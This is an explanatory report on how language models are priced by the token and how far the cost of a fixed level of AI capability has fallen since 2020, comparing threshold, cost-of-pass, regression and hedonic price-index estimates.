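# The falling price of language models and who can use advanced AI

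## How access to language models is sold

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a written request. It can draft a letter, explain a clause in a contract, or write software. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers inside the program, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. They then run it on specialised chips in data centres. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the one-off cost of building a model at $1 million to $400 million. Each request adds a small cost for chip time and electricity, and sellers mostly charge according to use. The best-known sellers and their models are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

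The price of using language models has fallen steeply since 2020, raising hopes that cheap models will give everyone the same tools. Whether that hope is justified depends partly on what counts as the price, since a bill for a language model has several parts.

### Tokens and the parts of a bill

Sellers measure use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article comes to about 1,000 tokens. The count varies with the language, the kind of content, and the model's tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the same text comes to about 30% more tokens on the company's current small model than on the one before it.

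Prices are per million tokens, and there are several for each model. The input price covers everything the user sends: the question, any attached documents and, in a long conversation, the earlier exchanges. The output price covers what the model generates, and on the current OpenAI and Anthropic models it is five times the input price. A third price, for cached input, applies when a customer sends the same material again and the seller has kept a processed copy. OpenAI works out the total by applying each rate to its own category of tokens and adding up:

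cost = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Caching, which stores input for reuse, can greatly reduce the cost of some kinds of work. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list, gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable model on sale. Per million tokens, it charges $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $10 for storing material for 30 minutes. Asking ten questions about a 100,000-token contract costs $8.00 in input if the contract is sent each time. Storing it once and reusing the copy for the other nine questions costs $1.36.

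Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while working towards an answer. Sellers bill them as output, even though the user may never look at them. Google, for example, labels its output prices "including thinking tokens". Customers can usually choose how much reasoning to pay for. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, has five effort settings from "low" to "max", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

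The choice of effort setting can greatly affect the cost of a request. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, asked that small model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, using the same one-line request at different settings. At low effort the drawing took seven seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At maximum effort it took just over five minutes, used 67,647 output tokens and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much at the same price per token.

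All these figures are list prices, posted publicly before any discounts, and many customers pay a different price. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case and halves its rates for work that can wait in a queue. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service on GPT-6.2 Astra, and will charge six times from March 2027.

### What one question costs

Suppose someone asks a question that takes 1,000 input tokens, about a page and a half of background, and the model generates 5,000 output tokens. If the visible answer is 750 words long, it uses about 1,000 of the output tokens, and the other 4,000 are reasoning. The table shows what the question would cost at December 2026 list prices on GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model (one of the most capable on sale at a given date), and on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model.

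| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $8.00 | $0.10 |
| Output price per million tokens | $40.00 | $0.50 |
| 1,000 input tokens | 0.80 cents | 0.01 cents |
| 5,000 output tokens | 20.00 cents | 0.25 cents |
| Total | 20.8 cents | 0.26 cents |

A frontier answer from Astra costs 80 times as much as one from Luna, so $10 buys 48 such answers from Astra and about 3,800 from Luna. Anthropic's prices match these at both ends. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the company's strongest generally available model, and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. For all four models, output makes up 96% of the bill, and on the assumptions above most of that output is reasoning.

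Fees for extras can change how models compare on price. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, on top of the tokens that the search results add. The one-cent fee for a single search is almost four times the price of the whole answer on Luna, but adds about a twentieth to the price on Astra. As token prices fall, such fixed fees make up a larger share of the total.

### Four ways to get a model

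Software developers pay by the token. They connect their programs to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They pay only for what their programs use, in US dollars, normally by credit card.

Most individuals who pay for a model probably never see a token price, because they subscribe to a chat application, paying a monthly fee for use up to some limit. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Pro, Max and Ultra plans, along with Team and Enterprise plans for organisations, and all five include Claude Fable 5.2. When Anthropic cuts the price of a million tokens, a developer's next bill goes down, but a subscriber gains only if the company also lowers the monthly fee or allows more use for it.

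Free plans offer less than paid ones. Anthropic's free plan, for example, does not include Fable 5.2. Google also offers developers a free tier. For its speech-translation model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, Google uses free users' data to improve its products but does not use paying users' data this way.

The fourth route is to download the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model without paying the developer per token. However, large models like DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Du notes that it uses only 37 billion of them at a time, but the machine has to hold them all. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes. Smaller open models can run on a laptop, and people can use the large ones by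 paying hosting companies per token.

### List prices since 2020

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020 at $60 per million input tokens. In the table below, the rows up to 2025 come from Du's collection of milestone prices, and the rest come from the developers' own price lists.

| Date | Model | Input price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | $60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
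| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $2 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 |

The most recent price cuts came in quick succession. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less, which it attributed to improvements in caching and in how it runs the models (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Two weeks later, Anthropic cut the price of its small model to match Luna's. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at lower rates than GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*), cutting the input price from $10 to $8. Anthropic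 made the same cut between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

Du's headline figure, a 600-fold fall in under five years, comes from the top of this list, where the price drops from $60 for GPT-3 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Other comparisons from the same list give very different results. Between the strongest model of 2020 and the strongest of today, the price fell from $60 to $8, or 7.5-fold. From GPT-4.1 in April 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose fourfold. At the cheap end, the price has not changed in almost two years, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-6 Luna have the same input price.

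Du fits separate price trends to cheap, mid-priced and flagship models and finds that prices fell fastest among the cheap models and showed hardly any trend among the flagships. Sorting the models this way helps less than it might seem to, because Du defines the classes by price. A flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the flagship class, so the flagship trend doesn't capture that drop.

### Why the list misleads

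The list is a flawed comparison because it tracks prices across different products. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a far better model than GPT-3, and according to Du it also beats GPT-4, priced at $30, on most benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is the usual way to measure what a model can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, both using tools such as web search. But one benchmark is not enough to tell which model is best. On AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%.

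Benchmarks show improvements that the price list does not. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model scores 1,620 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office and professional work, while GPT-6 Luna, at the same price of $0.10, scores 1,437. Haiku 4.5, which came out a year earlier and cost ten times as much per token, scores 735. A buyer who kept paying the same price would have got a much better model each year. Economists prefer to track the price of a fixed capability, which is what a given score costs at successive dates. That price has fallen many-fold a year.

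Models also differ in how many tokens they use per answer. Haiku 5.5's list price is 90% below Haiku 4.5's, but Anthropic estimates that customers pay only about 75% less on average. Part of the gap comes from the new model's tokenizer, which produces 30% more tokens for the same text. Willison calls this a hidden price increase. On its own, it would bring the bill to 13% of what it was, not 25%. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, but extra reasoning tokens and long prompts are likely causes, since Anthropic charges five times the rate for prompts above 100,000 tokens.

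A model with a higher token price can also cost less per task. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, so that the cost per task (the price per token multiplied by the tokens used) is lower than one would expect from the token price. Willison's maximum-effort pelican drawing cost 3.4 cents on Haiku 5.5, which would buy about 850 tokens from a model priced at $40 per million. A frontier model at that price would have been cheaper if it drew an equally good pelican in fewer tokens than that. It might not be able to, since Haiku's low-effort drawing, which had a poorer bicycle, took more than twice as many.

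### From cheap models to equal use

Du calls economists' neglect of token prices a consequential gap because these prices "determine who can access AI capabilities". Many people hope, for the same reason, that falling prices will make the use of AI equal. That argument depends on four premises, all of them necessary.

1. A given capability gets cheaper, so that what only an expensive model can do today, a cheap one will do before long.
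2. Users' own prices fall with it, whether they pay by the token, by the month or through an employer or school.
3. Price is what keeps people out, and those who do not use AI now would use it if it cost them less.
4. Those who get in benefit alike, whatever their schooling, their language or their line of work.

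## The falling price of a fixed level of capability

The first premise, that a given capability gets cheaper, has the most evidence. Since 2024, several groups have estimated how fast the price falls, with results ranging from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. They all measure the price of inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, and exclude the cost of building the model. They also use the same basic procedure, so most of the disagreement comes from a few choices within it.

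### The threshold method

An analyst picks a benchmark score and finds, for each date, the cheapest model on sale that reaches at least that score. The analyst then fits a trend line to the prices of those models.

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it correctly answered 33% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The research group Epoch AI lists each later model that became the cheapest one scoring at least 33%, with a single price that blends its input and output rates.

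| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

A model joins the list only if it is cheaper than every earlier model that meets the capability threshold. It may far exceed the threshold, as Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, did. So by December 2024, 12 cents bought a much better model than the one that had cost $37.50, but the price series doesn't reflect that improvement.

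Prices that fall by a steady proportion make a straight line when plotted as logarithms, so analysts usually fit

ln(price) = a − b × t

where t is time in years. The price then falls by a factor of e^b each year. Epoch AI's line for this series starts at $53 in March 2023 and ends at 8 cents in December 2024, a fall of about 40-fold a year. The actual prices on those dates were $37.50 and 12 cents, and comparing only those two gives 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because of what happened in between. In the spring of 2024 the price dropped from $6.00 to 13 cents in under eleven weeks, as small models from Anthropic and Google caught up with GPT-4, and then it hardly moved for seven months. The fitted rate spreads that jump over the whole period.

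The method used to fit the trend line can matter even more. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) applies the threshold method to Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the line's errors in price, gives a halving time of 2.43 months, or about 31-fold a year. On the same data, minimising the errors in date gives 1.03 months, or more than 3,000-fold a year. Ordinary least squares is the usual choice and always gives the slower fall.

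The measured fall in price also depends on the score chosen as the fixed level. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-4's 33% was not far above that. A small, cheap model can reach such a score with little scientific knowledge.

### Early estimates, from 10-fold to 900-fold

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was an early use of the method. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that could score 42 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is about what GPT-3 scored. When OpenAI fully released GPT-3 in November 2021, it was the only model that reached that score, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, reached it for 6 cents per million tokens, a 1,000-fold fall, or 10-fold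 a year. The price of scoring 83, which no model had managed before GPT-4, fell 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024, or about 12-fold a year.

The two rates agree well, but the data behind them are rough. Appenzeller averaged input and output prices, searched only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warned that developers may have trained their models on the test questions. If the later models had seen the questions, they needed less ability than GPT-3 to score 42, so the price of a given level of ability fell more slowly than the price of that score.

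Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI made a broader comparison in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). They used six benchmarks and set thresholds at the scores of successive well-known models, starting with GPT-3. The price of reaching these scores fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year.

That range is partly due to how long each series ran. At the slow end, Epoch AI tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU for 19 months, during which it fell from $2.00 to 7 cents. The 900-fold figure comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 for GPT-4o itself to 12 cents for Phi 4. That series has four models and covers only seven months of 2024, so the annual figure assumes that the price would keep falling at the same rate for another five months.

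Phi 4 had a large part in this. At 12 cents, it was the cheapest model to match GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o was the newest of the three, so the price of matching its score fell over the shortest period and shows the steepest fall. Epoch AI noted that the fastest drops all came in the last year of its data and might not persist.

These estimates are also prices per token, and models differ in how many tokens they use. According to a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI estimated six trends from actual token counts and found that the cost of running the benchmarks had fallen about as fast as the price per token. But its data stopped in early 2025, when models that reason at length before answering had been on sale for only a few months.

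### Paying for correct answers

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-pass*, changed what the price refers to. Their measure is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct

A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and gets half its answers right has a cost-of-pass of 2 cents. A model that costs 5 cents per attempt and gets nine out of ten right has a cost-of-pass of 5.6 cents, so the less accurate model is cheaper per correct answer. This assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and retry until they get one, which is realistic for code that can be checked with tests but much less so for a medical question.

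Erol and colleagues found that cost-of-pass fell at very different rates even within mathematics. It fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and 3.23-fold a year on the 2024 papers of AIME, a harder contest for American school students. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and makes the most careful attempt so far to calculate each model's cost from the tokens it used.

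The cost of running each model on a benchmark was the number of tokens it needed for the whole benchmark, reasoning included, multiplied by the price at the cheapest provider. The token counts came from Epoch AI, and the prices came from archived copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, from April 2024 to November 2025. The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, mock AIME papers, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models have to fix real faults in software. The data for GPQA Diamond alone included 138 prices for 93 models.

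Instead of following one threshold at a time, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a single regression to models of every score:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ measures the yearly change in log cost between models with equal scores. On GPQA Diamond, cost falls by an estimated factor of 5.3 a year, which corresponds to a β₂ of about −1.67.

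The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), with the score written as a fraction. It stretches the scale near the top, where each extra point is harder to gain. Moving from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the logit, while moving from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Without this step, the regression would give too little weight to gains near 100% and underrate the models that achieved them.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their main regression on the Pareto frontier of price and score. They dropped any model for which an earlier one had both a better score and a lower price, since a buyer trying to save money would have had no reason to choose it.

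| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier sample | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in prices a year. The software result is very weak because it depends on 13 data points and its interval includes no fall in prices. Prices certainly fell for the other two benchmarks, but the rate could easily be half or twice the central estimate.

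The estimated price decline is considerably slower when all models are included. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were prioritizing other things, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test. Buyers get the faster decline if they keep switching to the best deal. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a hedonic index, which statistically holds quality constant across thousands of models on the market, and finds a much slower decline still.

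Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens of reasoning models, had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and left out the years before April 2024, when the market was new and prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch AI's check on token counts suggests that the choice of period and models matters more than counting the extra tokens, at least up to early 2025.

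Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond scores into bands and, like Cottier and colleagues, found that prices fell at uneven rates. The cost of reaching the highest band, needed for the hardest questions, fell 31-fold a year (97%), while the cost of reaching the lowest, good enough for easy questions, fell only 1.7-fold (about 40%).

The same data also show how much model performance improves each year on a fixed budget. On GPQA Diamond, frontier models improved by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. A buyer who starts with a model that scores 50% could, a year later, get one that scores about 79% if spending per question can rise, or 66% if it cannot. On the mock AIME exams, the budget makes little difference, with corresponding scores of 93% and 90%. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be because developers improved mathematics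 through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which does not in itself make a model more expensive to run.

### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a much larger analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, with data since 2023. One model can have many prices, depending on how much reasoning the customer pays for. Epoch AI therefore draws a curve for each model that relates its cost to its score at different levels of effort, as Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026) explains. Epoch AI then overlays the curves. The lowest line along them shows the cheapest way to buy each score at a given date, and Epoch AI tracks how that line moves.

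On average, the cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost is left after a year (0.53⁴), a nearly 13-fold fall. Roodman and Bye (2026) add in the summary of *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021. They regard the numbers as reasonably representative of reality but warn against reading them as exact.

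The average covers subjects in which the cost fell at different rates. It fell 50–52% a quarter in mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year, and 39–43% a quarter in game-based puzzles, or 7- to 10-fold a year. Small differences in the quarterly rate compound, so over two years a 7-fold annual fall makes the same score 49 times cheaper, and a 19-fold annual fall makes it 361 times cheaper.

The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. At first the cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye tentatively suggest that a company can charge a premium for something no one else sells, until competitors catch up and better technology brings the price down. The decline then slows, they suggest, because less of the premium is left.

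This pattern may partly explain what Gundlach and colleagues saw in their score bands. GPT-4 reached 33% on GPQA Diamond more than a year before their data begin, so only the higher scores were new during the period they studied. Their price declines of 31-fold and 1.7-fold are broadly similar to Epoch AI's 75-fold for a new level and 4.7-fold for one that is two years old. Because models nearly always reach higher scores later, the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of age.

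Most of the saving on a new capability therefore comes early. That supports the argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that even if the newest models are expensive to run, the cost need not burden users for long. Other recent figures are higher than 13-fold. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task, puts the fall over the year to August 2026 at about 30-fold and describes it as accelerating. The average price decline across the market can accelerate even though Epoch AI finds that the decline for each capability slows as it ages, because new capabilities keep arriving.

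### A 725-fold fall in 18 months

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with two models. By their estimate, an OpenAI reasoning model released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The unrounded prices differ by a factor of 725.

A 725-fold fall in price over 18 months is equivalent to an 81-fold fall per year (725 raised to the power of 12/18). The true rate is a little higher because the gap was slightly under 18 months. This is more than six times the 13-fold average in the same analysis. At 13-fold a year, the price after 18 months would have been 0.64 cents, 16 times what GPT-5.6 Luna cost.

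The slowdown with age explains some of the difference, because the 18 months include the period when a price falls fastest. If the rate started at 75-fold a year and slowed steadily to 4.7-fold over two years, the price would have fallen about 137-fold in 18 months, to 0.22 cents. The actual price was five times lower than that. This example comes from the fast end of the data, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user can expect.

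The starting point is also somewhat uncertain. Roodman and Bye call the January 2025 model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on that date and did not release o3 itself until April 2025. If the 30-cent figure is for o3, the fall took about 15 months and the yearly rate is nearly 200-fold.

### Why the price falls

In 2024, Appenzeller listed six causes of the price decline: better chips, quantization, more efficient software, smaller models, better training after the initial phase, and competition from open models. Some of these reduce the computing an answer takes. Quantization, for instance, stores a model's parameters with fewer digits. Appenzeller expected the usual precision to fall from 16 bits per parameter to 4, which at least quadruples the work a chip can do.

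Shrinking the model has an even larger effect. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU. Llama 3.2 3B, with about 3 billion, scores 64% in Epoch AI's data. Appenzeller attributes this mainly to developers now training small models on far more text than they once thought worthwhile. The extra training raises the one-off cost of building the model, but each answer then takes less chip time.

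Developers can also get a good small model through distillation, which means training it to imitate the output of a larger model that needs far more computing to run. Distillation could help explain why the newest capabilities get cheap so fast, since a developer can start copying a strong model as soon as it exists. Gundlach and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for the 31-fold rate in their highest band, along with the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek-V3 uses, which activates only part of the model for each token. They do not measure how much either contributes.

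Gundlach and colleagues separate the effects of hardware, competition and algorithmic efficiency on prices. Algorithmic efficiency includes distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data. Their method depends on open-weight models, which anyone can host, so a company that charges much more than its costs will lose customers to a cheaper host. They therefore assume that the price of open models stays close to the cost of the chips that run them, and that a fall in this price mainly reflects better technology. Closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can sell, may also get cheaper because the sellers' margins shrink.

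Dividing the yearly fall in open-model prices by the improvement in hardware gives the part due to algorithmic efficiency. Dividing the fall for closed models by the fall for open ones gives the part due to competition. The table applies these steps to the published rates for the frontier sample, using the rate for all models in place of a rate for closed ones.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
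|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |

In each column, the last three factors multiply to give the total. Algorithmic efficiency is the largest factor, at about threefold a year on both benchmarks. On a log scale, it accounts for 70% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and 48% on the mock AIME papers. Competition's share varies much more, at 9% on GPQA Diamond and 37% on the mock AIME papers.

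Gundlach and colleagues take their hardware figure from an Epoch AI analysis by Rahman (2024), *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the factor is 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues instead read the result as a 30% fall in cost, which gives 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. With 1.3, the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency rises to about 3.5-fold a year, which would slightly strengthen their main conclusion.

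A more serious weakness is that the rates themselves are uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval is 2.2 to 9.6 for open models and 2.4 to 11.5 for all models. These intervals overlap so much that the data are compatible with competition having no effect or a large one. The threefold figure also applies only to open models on the frontier. Among all the open models in the GPQA data, cost at a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from hardware improvements alone.

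Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware. They treat this as similar to their own estimate, but it comes to about 1.8-fold a year, which is closer to the rate in their lowest score band than to their threefold average.

The assumption about open models is plausible but may be partly wrong. If few companies hosted open models in early 2024 and many did by late 2025, the hosts' margins probably shrank too, and competition caused some of the price decline that the calculation attributes to algorithms. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier version of the analysis, found that open-model prices fell more slowly than prices in general, and at more even rates across quality levels. It also found an irregular drop in the general trend around May 2024, which may have come from cheap open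 models forcing down the price of new closed ones. That competition would itself have resulted from technical improvements in the open models.

Another objection is that AI companies may be selling below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr points out that investors have let these companies run large losses, and expects that the price curve would be much flatter if those losses were included. But a constant subsidy lowers the price without making it fall faster, so subsidies could explain the trend only if the loss on each unit of computing grew every year. Companies that host other developers' open models also have less reason to sell at a loss, and on GPQA Diamond open models got cheaper almost as fast as the rest. On the mock AIME papers, growing subsidies could explain part of the extra 2.5-fold.

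The price cuts of autumn 2026 seem to have several causes. OpenAI cited efficiency gains for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Franzen notes that both models also beat their predecessors on benchmarks. Anthropic's matching cut looks more like a response to a competitor.

How long prices can keep falling depends on what is lowering them. Hardware has improved steadily, and nobody has shown where better training and design will stop helping. Other sources of savings are limited. Once sellers have cut their profit margins to zero, further price cuts have to come from lower costs. A developer who has already gone from 16 bits per parameter to 4 can halve the number only twice more before reaching a single bit.

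## Quality-adjusted price indices and why they disagree

The estimates so far track the cheapest way to reach a given score. To measure price changes across a whole market, economists usually build a price index, which averages the price changes of many products into one series, set to 100 in a starting month. New language models appear every month, and two standard methods count them differently. For this market, one method shows prices falling 7% a year and the other about 40%.

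### Matched-model and hedonic indices

A matched-model index compares each product only with itself. For every model on sale in both January and February, the analyst divides the February price by the January price. The analyst then averages these ratios, usually with a geometric mean, and multiplies the monthly averages together to get a series. If one of three models halves its price and the other two stay the same, the result is the cube root of 0.5 × 1 × 1, or 0.79, a fall of 21%. A model released in February has no January price, so it enters the calculation only in March, and the index never reflects whether it was a better deal than the older models.

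A hedonic index puts a price on quality. The analyst fits a regression to the prices of all the models on sale over several months:

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month) + error

The price gradient, β, measures how much more a better model costs at a given time. The month effects, δ, measure how the price of a model of constant capability changes from month to month, and they make up the index.

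A hypothetical market with three models shows how far two price indices can diverge. Models A, B and C launch in January, February and March, each at $2 per million tokens, and all stay on sale at that price. Each model is one unit more capable than the last.

The hedonic calculation requires a value for one unit of capability, which has to come from models other than A, B and C. Those three all cost the same, so a regression on them alone would give a β of zero and no fall in price. Suppose that elsewhere in the market a model one unit better costs twice as much, so that β is ln 2, or about 0.69.

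| Month | On sale | Average price | Average capability | Matched-model index | Hedonic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | $2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| February | A, B | $2 | 0.5 | 100 | 71 |
| March | A, B, C | $2 | 1 | 100 | 50 |

The matched-model index is right for a firm that keeps using A, since the same tokens cost it as much in March as in January. A firm that chooses again in March gets C for $2, a quarter of the $8 that a model two units above A costs elsewhere. The hedonic index falls only by half because it averages over all the models on sale, including A and B, which nobody choosing again would buy.

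### Zhu's index

Zhu calculated both kinds of index from 21,024 posted prices for text and code models sold through APIs, nearly all recovered from archived web pages. The unit is a listing, or one model on one provider's price list, so an open-weight model hosted by ten companies counts ten times. The main results run from January 2025 to July 2026 and cover 496 models.

Measuring capability was harder, since no benchmark covers all the models. Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks using a method from educational testing, where examiners also have to compare people who sat different papers:

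logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A high score on a hard benchmark raises the estimate of θ more than the same score on an easy one. New benchmarks replace old ones, so ten "anchor" benchmarks, each with scores for models from both before and after July 2024, link the two periods. Zhu fitted the anchors first and held them fixed while adding the other 54. One unit on the finished scale is one standard deviation of capability.

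In the earliest data, a model one standard deviation better cost about 2.2 times as much, and by the end only about 1.6 times as much. A single regression over the whole period would hide that decline, so Zhu ran a separate regression for each 13-month window, kept only the price change between its last two months, and joined those changes into a series.

The results are annual log rates, or yearly changes in the natural logarithm of price. Log rates can be added and subtracted, which makes estimates easier to compare. A price that falls at a log rate of 0.51 is e^−0.51, or 60%, of its starting level after a year.

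The matched-model index fell by 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%. The main hedonic index, whose method Zhu fixed in advance, fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 (10% to 59%). If the hedonic index is right, the matched-model index misses 86% of the decline in log points.

The regression also splits each movement of the index into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

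Average list prices rose by 0.07 a year, so price cuts contributed nothing to the fall. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year at the going price gradient. Together, these changes give the net fall of 0.51 a year. Models already on sale became slightly cheaper while the average price rose, so the mix shifted towards more expensive models. Buyers gained because new models were much better than older ones at similar prices, much as in the invented market.

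The result changes only modestly with the details of the calculation. Using different mixes of input and output tokens gives values between 0.44 and 0.57, and allowing for differences between providers gives 0.60.

### A fall that came in steps

The index dropped in a few months and hardly moved in the others, although the yearly rate suggests a steady decline. The table shows the three largest drops in the log index.

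| Month | Change in log index | Change from models already on sale | Main newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | +0.002 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | −0.001 | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | +0.001 | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |

February and September account for half of the total fall. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in any of the three months, which is why the matched-model index barely moved. When Zhu reran the calculation without September's releases, that month's drop disappeared. Most of those releases were small, cheap models from OpenAI, so the measured fall depends heavily on one company's release schedule.

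The main index stopped falling in 2025. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28, so there was no clear movement in either direction. Starting the series one month later, after the February drop, lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Because the rate depends this much on a few launches, it is a weak basis for forecasts.

An earlier version of the paper gave 0.73, a figure that still circulates. That version ran to August 2026, the only month for which Zhu read prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The two sources had few listings in common. Of July's 295 listings, 286 were missing in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet the 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero. Because the index moves mainly when listings appear, the change of source made it look as if many better deals had arrived. Zhu decided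 to end the index at July after seeing the August figure, which overrode a rule set beforehand, but the evidence for the decision is strong.

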